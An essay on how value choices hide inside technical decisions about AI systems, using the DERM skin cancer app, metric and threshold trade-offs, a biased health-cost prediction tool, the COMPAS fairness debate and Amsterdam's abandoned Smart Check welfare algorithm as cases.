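# Ethical questions inside technical problems: transparency, explicability and trustworthiness in AI systems

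## What does it mean for a technical problem to conceal an ethical one?

People who build an artificial intelligence (AI) system make many decisions that look like pure engineering, such as which data to collect, which measure of success to report, and how sure the system must be before anyone acts on its output. Some of these decisions also determine who is harmed when the system is wrong. A technical problem conceals an ethical one when people treat an open question about what they ought to do or accept as one that measurement alone could answer. Ethicists, standard-setters and lawmakers now use the terms transparency, explicability and trustworthiness to bring such questions back under moral judgement.

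DERM, an app for detecting skin cancer, reports "99.8% accuracy". A technician photographs a mole through a magnifying lens on a smartphone and gets an assessment within seconds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) points out that melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is so rare in the general population that a program answering "no melanoma" to everyone would score about as well. DERM's maker, Skin Analytics, was making a narrower claim. In Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8 percent accuracy rate*, the figure is for "ruling out cancer", which most plausibly means the share of all-clears that are correct. A different measure is the share of melanomas caught, which was 93.7% for DERM+, a related version, in a study that Dermsquared's *AAD* (2026) reports.

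Whether a hospital should use the app also depends on how many missed cancers a shorter waiting list is worth and whose cancers are missed, so these numbers alone can't settle it. NICE's *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use* reports one public body's decision. NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on what to adopt, recommended DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence. It also required an extra check by a health professional for patients with black or brown skin, for whom the app's use is less certain. Someone had to judge, beyond what the test scores showed, that the check was worth the extra staff time where evidence was limited.

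### How a predictive system reaches a decision

DERM uses machine learning, in which a program extracts patterns from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Ratti, in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, divides such a system into a training sample, a training engine and a learned model. For DERM, the sample is a large set of photographs of moles, with laboratory results for those that doctors removed. The engine is the procedure that adjusts the program until its answers fit those results. The learned model is the resulting program, which the clinic applies to new patients. Ratti also separates a system's task from its goal. For example, a system might classify a customer's profile (the task) in order to decide a mortgage application (the goal). People can object to the goal even when the system does the task flawlessly.

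A model of this kind typically produces a score, a number that measures how strongly a photograph resembles the cancers in the sample. Somebody must then choose a decision threshold, the score above which the output leads to action, here a referral to a specialist. A low threshold produces many false positives, healthy people who are referred to the specialist. A high threshold produces more false negatives, people with cancer who are sent home. For a given model, reducing one kind of error generally increases the other, so whoever sets the threshold also decides how many healthy people may be frightened to keep one patient from going untreated.

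The sample often lacks what the builders care about, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. A laboratory result is a close proxy for cancer, but medical spending is a much looser proxy for medical need, because people who cannot get care spend little on it no matter how ill they are.

Language models, which came into wide use in the 2020s, learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chat assistants are built on these models. Their output is writing, and a laboratory test cannot show whether a paragraph of advice is balanced or rude. People have to judge that, and the developer has to choose those people and tell them what to look for.

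A system is opaque to a person who cannot know or understand how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* gives the example of a bank's system that refuses someone a credit card. The applicant usually cannot find out how the system reached that result. With many machine learning systems, the programmers do not really know either, because they cannot tell which patterns in the data the model picked up. Even if the bank disclosed everything it knew, the applicant might still not learn the full reason for the refusal. Some philosophers suspect there is a deeper opacity that nobody could remove even in principle. Opacity matters ethically because bias in a system's decisions is hard to detect when nobody can see why the system makes them.

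### Facts, norms and kinds of value

"The app misses six melanomas in a hundred" is a descriptive statement, about what is the case. "A hospital may use an app that misses six melanomas in a hundred" is a normative statement, about what is acceptable or what someone ought to do. More testing can make the first statement more precise, but it can't establish the second without a premise about how much harm is tolerable. Facts matter a great deal to that premise. For instance, a hospital would want to know how often its own doctors miss melanomas. But as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe, it would then have to decide whether the app should match the average doctor or the best one.

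Philosophers also distinguish epistemic values, which concern knowledge, from ethical ones. Accuracy, simplicity and reproducibility make a model a better source of knowledge, while fairness, privacy and the avoidance of harm concern how people treat one another. The distinction is sound, but a choice about accuracy can involve both kinds of value. Accuracy is usually measured as the share of all answers that are correct, so a missed melanoma counts the same as a false alarm. That is reasonable for counting mistakes, but a missed melanoma can kill a patient, whereas a false alarm might cause a few weeks of worry. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call this kind of decision a techno-normative choice, meaning one that is technical in form but also settles a question of value.

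The last distinction is between valuing something for itself and valuing it as a means. One person may want transparency because outsiders who can inspect a system will catch its errors. Another may hold that a bank owes its applicants an explanation of its decisions even if explaining them improves nothing. Cheon (2025) describes a related split over explicability. Many scholars want it because they expect it to raise users' trust, while others want it for the sake of human autonomy, people's capacity to direct their own lives. If experiments showed that explanations do not raise trust, the argument from trust would fail, but the argument from autonomy could survive.

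### Unnoticed, defaulted or disguised

A technical problem can conceal an ethical question in at least three ways, and each calls for a different response. In the simplest case, nobody notices the question. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner recalled how the American disability movement of the 1970s pointed out that ordinary buses, pavements and plumbing shut many disabled people out of public life. Winner attributed this to long neglect, as hardly any of the designers had meant to exclude anyone. A well-meaning developer of a skin cancer app can make a similar mistake by balancing the test photographs separately for sex and ethnicity without checking how the model performs on black women.

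Sometimes people notice the ethical question but still follow a default. A team may know that a missed melanoma is worse than a false alarm, yet report accuracy because every comparable paper does, or leave the threshold at one half because that is the software's default setting. Both choices imply that the two errors are equally bad, but the team feels no obligation to defend that assumption because no one ever stated it.

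The third possibility, and the hardest to prove, is that someone knowingly disguises an ethical problem as a technical one. Winner's best-documented case is Cyrus McCormick II's reaper factory in Chicago, which added new moulding machines in the mid-1880s at an estimated cost of $500,000. The change looked like modernisation, but the machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then McCormick had used them to replace the skilled workers who had organised the union, as he had intended.

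The evidence for Winner's more famous case is much weaker. Winner took the story from Robert Caro's biography of Robert Moses, who directed New York's major public works from the 1920s to the 1970s. In this story, Moses had some two hundred bridges over the Long Island parkways built too low for buses, so that poor and black New Yorkers could not easily reach the park at Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the evidence of intention to two late interviews, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a planner who had measured the bridges. Joerges added that American parkways barred buses and trucks anyway, and that other roads led to the beaches.

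Measurements have since given the story some support. Campanella, a historian of city planning, compared 20 of Moses's original bridges with 20 on other parkways of the period and found Moses's substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021). That tells against Joerges's view that Moses built as any parks commissioner would have. It is no direct evidence of motive. The ban on buses does not rule the motive out either, since a government can lift a ban far more easily than it can raise two hundred bridges. So the low clearances are well established, and the purpose is plausible and thinly documented. Winner (2020), in *The whale and the reactor*, stood by the story, while suggesting that the bridges can prompt people to look for other political artefacts whatever one thinks of them. (Joerges had complained that the tale changed with every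 retelling, and Winner's own preface moves the bridges from the parkways to the Long Island Expressway.)

The quarrel matters for AI because we can show that a design settled a value question by looking only at the design and its effects. We need evidence of what a company's people knew and wanted only if we claim that the company disguised a value choice. The accuracy measure, for example, weighs the two errors equally whatever its user intended.

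Some cases don't fit any of these descriptions well. Researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton. Each machine cost more than $50,000, which only large growers could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost. Winner knew of nobody who thought this was a plot. Agricultural research had served big producers for so long that its idea of an improvement already favoured them. This is close to a default, but it is part of a whole field's habits, so no engineer can simply change it. Machine learning has inherited a similar habit of testing models by ranking them against one another, although a hospital needs to know what will happen to its patients.

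### From the politics of artefacts to AI principles

Winner was answering the natural objection that people have politics and things do not. Winner agreed that one must look at the society around a machine, but replied that taking this advice literally makes the machine itself irrelevant. Winner defends two claims in the essay. The first is that designers often could have built a thing differently, and that their choice distributes power and advantage. The second is that some technologies require a particular political order, as the atom bomb requires a rigid chain of command. The argument that AI design conceals value choices depends only on the first, more modest claim.

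In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science summarises by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when police records reflect whom the police chose to stop. Technical bias comes from the constraints of the technology. Emergent bias appears only in use, for example when a clinic applies a system to patients unlike those its builders had in mind. A careful engineer can remove every technical flaw and still deliver a biased system, because the bias may come from social practices or from how the system is used. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020) connects the three categories to present debates on fairness in machine learning.

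Then came the principles. In 2016 Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wrote that people should understand how the technology sees and analyses the world, and over the next three years companies, governments and expert bodies issued ethical principles for AI in quantity. Many borrowed from medical ethics, which already had four: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and distribute benefits and harms justly. Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed in 2018 to add explicability as a fifth, a proposal that Adams, a medical ethicist, examines for the use of AI by doctors. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group, an advisory body of the European Commission, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the era of AI principles as over by about 2020, and notes that most of the large technology firms' ethics or safety committees were dismantled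 in the years after. The vocabulary outlived them:

- Transparency is the availability of understandable and relevant information about a system to a given audience for a given purpose.
- Explicability joins intelligibility (how does it work?) to accountability (who is responsible for the way it works?).
- Trustworthiness is the property of deserving trust, and philosophers dispute whether an AI system can have it or can only be reliable.

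### New categories or new names, exposure or cover

One open dispute is whether these words mark new ethical categories or rename old ones. Explainability is the technical capacity to give reasons or causes for an output that a person can understand. Ratti grants that it looks like the only principle peculiar to AI, but argues that it reduces to older concerns such as justice, respect for autonomy and trust. If that is right, a hospital can judge DERM with the ethics it already applies to drugs and surgeons. Floridi and colleagues' fifth principle implies that the old four left something out. To show that, its defenders would have to identify a wrong that an opaque system does to someone and that the older concepts do not cover.

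The other dispute is whether these terms expose value choices or hide them. A demand for transparency can force a developer to write down why it chose one measure of error over another, which gives others a chance to object. Calling a system "trustworthy" can hide such choices. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) observe that the expert group's guidelines never define trustworthiness and are mostly about ways to promote it, so a company could complete the whole list without saying what would make its product deserve trust. In *Keep Trusting*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2024) defend the term, using an interpretation meant to capture how values enter into design and use.

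The disagreement matters more now that the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" without giving a number. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the technical standards under the Act to prescribe procedures. The companies that sell the systems, and in the end the authorities that check them, would then have to make the hard choices, such as how many missed melanomas are too many.

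## Which value choices are made when a predictive system is built?

The builders of a skin cancer app make choices that shape how many missed melanomas count as too many, long before a hospital asks that question. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four such choices in testing a system: which metrics (measures of performance) to use, how to balance them against one another, which data to measure them on, and what result is acceptable. Before any of this, someone has to choose what the system should predict. If that choice is wrong, the system can still pass every later test, because the builders will be testing it against the wrong thing.

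### What to predict

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to identify the patients who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a typical one in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). Stoyanovich (2024) reprints the study for students in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness*.

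The researchers had the software's inputs and scores, and the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Black patients therefore had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help, although the software did not use race as an input.

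The cause was the software's target, which was how much each patient would cost in the following year. The software predicted this about equally well for black and white patients. In the top 5% of scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of cost understated black patients' need for care relative to that of white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including the difficulty of getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them.

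To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

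Cost can be a reasonable target for prediction. The programmes exist partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. The model trained on cost was also better at identifying expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, against 12.1% for the model trained on chronic conditions. A hospital that mainly wants to find its most expensive patients therefore has some reason to prefer the cost model. The case against this product is strong because its stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and it failed by that standard.

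The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, says the researchers then offered to help other developers for free. Doctors, by contrast, had corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black, compared with an expected 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

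Later work makes such a target easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* re-examines the three targets with a tool called AEquity, which identified the least biased one using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. A hospital could run a similar check before buying a predictive system. It would still have to say what the programme is for, because the tool can only compare the targets it is given.

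### Which errors to count

The target for a skin cancer app is fairly uncontroversial, so the next question is how to measure success. Suppose a clinic tests two models on 10,000 moles, of which 100 are melanomas. Model A finds 90 of the melanomas and raises 990 false alarms, while Model B finds 60 and raises 99. The table also includes a program that labels every mole benign.

| | Always "benign" | Model A | Model B |
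|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found, of 100 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| False alarms, of 9,900 benign moles | 0 | 990 | 99 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 90% | 98.6% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 60% |
| Precision | no moles flagged | 8.3% | 37.7% |

Recall is the share of melanomas that the model finds. Precision is the share of flagged moles that are melanomas, so missed melanomas don't affect it. The useless program has the highest accuracy, model A the highest recall, and model B the highest precision.

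Model A misses 30 fewer melanomas than model B but raises 891 more false alarms, or 29.7 for each additional melanoma it catches. To choose between them, the clinic has to decide whether one missed melanoma is worse than 29.7 false alarms. Two people who agree on every measurement could still choose differently, because someone who thinks a missed melanoma is as bad as 100 false alarms should choose A, and someone who puts the figure at 10 should choose B.

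### How to combine the metrics

Developers often want a single number to rank models, and several popular metrics combine other measures into one. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas that the model finds and the share of benign moles that it clears. Model A scores 90% and model B scores 79.5%. The F1 score is a kind of average of precision and recall that drops sharply when either is low. On this metric, A scores 0.15 and B scores 0.46. These two standard metrics therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

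Each metric contains a judgement about errors that is hard to see from its name. Because there are 99 benign moles for every melanoma in this sample, balanced accuracy counts one missed melanoma as much as 99 false alarms. In a specialist clinic where one mole in twenty is a melanoma, it would count a missed melanoma as much as 19 false alarms. The weight changes only because the mix of patients is different, even though an untreated melanoma does the same harm to a patient in both places.

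An adjustable version of the F-score has a parameter, β, that gives recall more influence when it is above 1. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that β affects the balance in a non-linear way, so a team that knows its priorities can still struggle to express them. In the example, model B still scores higher than model A, by 0.54 to 0.30, when β is 2, although that setting seems to express a clear preference for finding cancers. Model A overtakes it only when β exceeds about 4.1. An auditor who saw only the final score would find it very hard to tell what the team had valued.

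A weighted sum of errors is easier to read, because anyone can see the weights and dispute them. The team can also report recall and precision separately and set a minimum for each, but choosing the minimums requires the same judgement. Minimums of 85% recall and 5% precision admit model A and exclude B, while minimums of 50% recall and 30% precision admit B and exclude A. Reporting the figures separately at least lets a hospital with different priorities make its own choice. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to justify their metrics and to report accuracy for particular groups of people, but it does not explicitly require them to report different metrics separately.

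Another common metric, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen melanoma a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole. AUROC is useful for comparing models early on, although it can mislead when one outcome is very rare. A clinic must still choose a threshold before it can use the model to refer patients.

### Whose photographs to test it on

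All these numbers depend on the test set, the examples that the builders keep out of training to see how the model handles new cases. Builders usually make the test set representative by stratified sampling, which keeps chosen characteristics in the same proportions as in the full dataset. They have to choose those characteristics, and they quickly run out of data as they add more. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and five age bands make 50 combinations, so a test set with 100 melanomas has an average of two for each combination, far too few to show whether the model works for older black women.

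Developers often compromise by balancing each characteristic separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this can hide discrimination against groups such as black women. For example, a test set of 500 white women and 500 black men is half women and half black, but contains no black women.

Some relevant characteristics are not demographic, such as which camera took the photograph and how hard the mole is to judge. Several photographs may also show the same patient. Keeping all of a patient's photographs in either the training set or the test set gives a better idea of how the app will perform on new patients, but makes it harder to balance the sets by type of mole.

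Statistical methods can express part of the uncertainty. In bootstrapping, the team draws many alternative test sets from its data and sees how much the score varies between them. But this cannot add patients who were never in the data. The scores for the whole population can fall within a narrow range even when the team knows almost nothing about how well the system works for a small group. Collecting more photographs from that group costs money, so the team has to decide which patients' risk is worth measuring well.

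### Where to draw the line

Once a model produces scores, the weights on the two errors determine the best decision threshold. Suppose the model gives a mole a probability p of being a melanoma. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, in whatever units one likes. If the clinic flags the mole, there is a probability of 1 − p that it was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the clinic sends the patient home, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

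p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the usual default. If a missed melanoma is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 0.048. The clinic should then refer even patients whose moles are 95% likely to be harmless.

The same rule applies to a court that uses a program to predict which defendants will reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that missing a future reoffender is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as harmful as wrongly flagging someone. Those estimates put the threshold for flagging a defendant anywhere from 28% down to 6%. Two courts could use identical software and still treat many defendants differently because they took their estimates from different studies.

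The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 5% of the moles given a probability of 5% are melanomas. Many models produce scores between 0 and 1 that are not calibrated, especially if cancers were much more common in the training sample than they will be in the clinic.

Some ethicists also object on moral grounds to multiplying one error by a factor, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, because it assumes that a patient's death and the efficiency of a health service belong on a single scale. One reply is that the clinic must choose a model anyway. If it picks B, it accepts 30 more missed melanomas in return for 891 fewer false alarms, whether or not anyone believes in such a scale. The clinic also doesn't need an exact factor to choose, since a doctor unsure whether a missed melanoma is as bad as 50 false alarms or 500 can still be confident that A is better.

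But a hospital can choose between two harms without deciding how many false alarms a death is worth. It might hold that it owes patients an app that misses no more cancers than its dermatologists do, and then reduce false alarms as far as that limit allows. This position is coherent, though departments with different limits may accept very different numbers of false alarms to prevent the same harm, and nobody will notice because nobody is comparing them. The objection therefore defeats the idea that the factor is a fact to be measured, but the hospital should still defend its choice of limit openly.

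Besides deciding which moles the app should flag, the hospital must decide whether to use the app at all. For this it needs an acceptance threshold, a minimum level of performance that depends on what the app is for. If the app replaces yearly check-ups with a dermatologist for high-risk patients, it ought to outperform dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a weaker app may still help. A hospital could even accept an app that does worse than its current procedure, if the app sorts the queue so that specialists see urgent patients sooner. But patients may find it harder to contest an app's judgement than a doctor's, which is a reason to set the threshold higher.

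The hospital must also decide how much uncertainty to accept. Model A found 90 of 100 melanomas, but with a sample of that size, its true recall could plausibly be between about 83% and 94%. If the hospital requires 85%, the model's measured recall meets the requirement, but its true recall may not. A larger trial would estimate recall more precisely, but patients would wait longer for an app that may well be good enough.

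### Two definitions of fairness

A predictive system's errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The best-known dispute about this concerns COMPAS, a program made by the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, with what happened over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated black people high risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. Among defendants who did reoffend, it had rated black people low risk about half as often as white people. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants.

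Northpointe answered that a high-risk rating from COMPAS was equally reliable for black and white defendants, because about the same share of those rated high risk in each group went on to reoffend. Chouldechova calls this predictive parity, and uses "error rate balance" for ProPublica's standard, which requires equal false positive and false negative rates across groups. Each side was right by its own definition, but a short derivation shows why COMPAS could not have satisfied both.

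Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. This share is the group's base rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, so it correctly flags p × N × (1 − FNR) people. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. For every correct flag there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The false positive rate, FPR, is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p) × N. The N cancels, which leaves

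FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool that predicts reoffending has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, it correctly flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 233 of the other 500 people, a false positive rate of 46.7%. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, it correctly flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 20%. People who don't reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in the first group as in the second, even though a high-risk label is equally likely to be correct in both.

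In the Broward County data, 51% of the 3,696 black defendants and 39% of the 2,454 white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal FNR, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The gap ProPublica found was larger, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. Some of Northpointe's defenders argued that ProPublica had set the cut-off for "high risk" too low, at 4 on a ten-point scale, and should have used 7. Chouldechova found a substantial imbalance at 7 too.

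Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores without a cut-off. They considered three conditions, which are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups among people who reoffend, and equal average scores across groups among people who do not. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting them only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a human judge who estimates risk.

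There is no mathematical reason to prefer one definition, but there are arguments for each. If scores were not calibrated, a judge who knew this would have an incentive to treat a black and a white defendant with the same score differently, which is a serious problem for a tool meant to guide judges. The argument for error rate balance is that a defendant who will not reoffend has done nothing to deserve a higher risk of a wrongful label than someone in another group. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment when courts punish high-risk defendants more severely. In the example above, if a high-risk label added a year to a defendant's sentence, people who would not have reoffended would serve about three months longer on average if they belonged to the group with the higher base rate.

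The effect of a wrong risk score depends on how the score is used. Some American agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support, so a wrong high-risk label may benefit the person who receives it. Chouldechova argues that fairness is a social and ethical concept, and that a tool can meet a statistical criterion and still have unfair effects.

The base rates are also open to question. COMPAS researchers can observe who comes into contact with the police again, but not who commits a crime. If the police watch some neighbourhoods more closely, the measured base rate there will be higher for the same behaviour. The identity holds for whatever rates researchers measure, so they can't use it to tell whether a difference of 51% to 39% reflects conduct or policing. The hospitals had the same problem of choosing a target.

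### Amsterdam tries to build a fair system

Amsterdam tried to make these choices deliberately. When residents apply for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. The city finds nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a program to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a greater share of those cases, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

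*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam followed more or less every recommendation for responsible AI. Officials knew how much harm such a system could do, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm, and had resigned over the scandal in 2021. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity.

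The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model learned from any mistakes caseworkers had made. It predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a vague target, and the city admitted that the staff who had applied this label interpreted it subjectively.

The city then had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model:

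| Measure | What it compares | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all applicants flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of flagged applicants flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of all applicants flagged wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |

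The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by three of these measures, but against Dutch applicants by the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose to equalise the false positive share, reasoning that needless investigations harm people and that every group should bear an equal part of that burden. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the efficiency of the model's predictions.

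This choice is defensible, but it can put applicants with nothing to investigate at unequal risk. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data were worth investigating, according to the caseworkers' labels, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. A model that wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group would satisfy the city's definition. But because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group had nothing to investigate, each of those applicants would face a 35% chance of a wrongful flag, against 26% for their Dutch counterparts. The non-Dutch applicants might reasonably prefer the city to equalise this chance, which is the false positive rate.

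Meanwhile, the people Smart Check would be used to assess had come to oppose it. The city's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients and advocates, first saw the plan in autumn 2021. In response to its criticism, the city used fewer variables and dropped age. In March 2022 the council nevertheless asked the city to end the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights and was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued with the project, which its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte had all approved.

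### What the city corrected, and what went wrong

The first test used real applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the results had no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city then tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

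To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. This weakened any link the model had learned between non-Western applicants' characteristics and suspicion. The gap in the false positive share almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

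Other gaps grew after Amsterdam's team reweighted the data, including the gap between the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model also became less fair to full-time parents, whom it had already wrongly flagged more often than other people. The city had not checked for bias against parents. Chouldechova and Kleinberg et al. proved that groups with different base rates cannot be equal on every measure at once. Lighthouse Reports go further and conclude that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Amsterdam's team did not have a more accurate model, and reweighting the data gave the existing one no new information about applicants.

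In 2023 the city ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the city's entry in the national register. Smart Check was meant to flag fewer people than the old procedure, but it flagged more and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

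The model flagged too many people because more than half of the applications in its training data had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. The city had set its decision threshold at 0.56. If 7% was close to the true share and the applicants were otherwise similar, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on an even split corresponds to a real probability of about 9%. By the rule derived earlier, acting on a probability that low makes sense only if missing a faulty application is about ten times as bad as investigating someone needlessly. The city had said almost the opposite about its priorities, and a higher threshold would have fixed this mismatch.

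The reversed bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse Reports do not claim to know its cause. In the Pulitzer Center version, a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports write that the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants any better.

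Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but conceded that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot was over. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* puts the end of the project in autumn 2024, probably by mistake.) The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Smart Check's public entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, now marks it as out of use. The entry was updated in September 2025 but still lists as an advantage that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

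### What engineering could not settle

Stopping the pilot meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that this was also a decision, though the city hardly treated it as one. The objection is fair, because if bias justified stopping the program, it also justified doing something about the caseworkers, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. Still, leaving a flawed practice in place is different from introducing a new one that the city cannot show to be better, particularly when the people affected have asked the city not to.

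The city had to choose whether to equalise the false positive share or the false positive rate, and whether to check for bias against parents as well as migrants. More data could have improved the threshold and perhaps explained the reversal, but it could not have settled these choices. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that a model that was fair to migrants overall might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Groups can always be divided further, so someone has to decide which ones to protect. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that the council was informed about Smart Check but never asked to vote on it. She thought the many protocols had obscured political questions, including what kind of profiling, if any, is justified.

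Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology argues in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that one can only really establish discrimination after it has happened, and that preventing it means addressing its deeper causes instead of optimising a model afterwards. The Participation Council's members had similarly wanted the city to address the rising cost of living, the constant demands for paperwork and its own distrust of welfare applicants.

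De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. Such a system would need many of the same methods and would also make mistakes, but a person wrongly flagged would receive an unnecessary letter about benefits rather than a visit from an investigator.

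## Which value choices are made when a language model is trained and tested?

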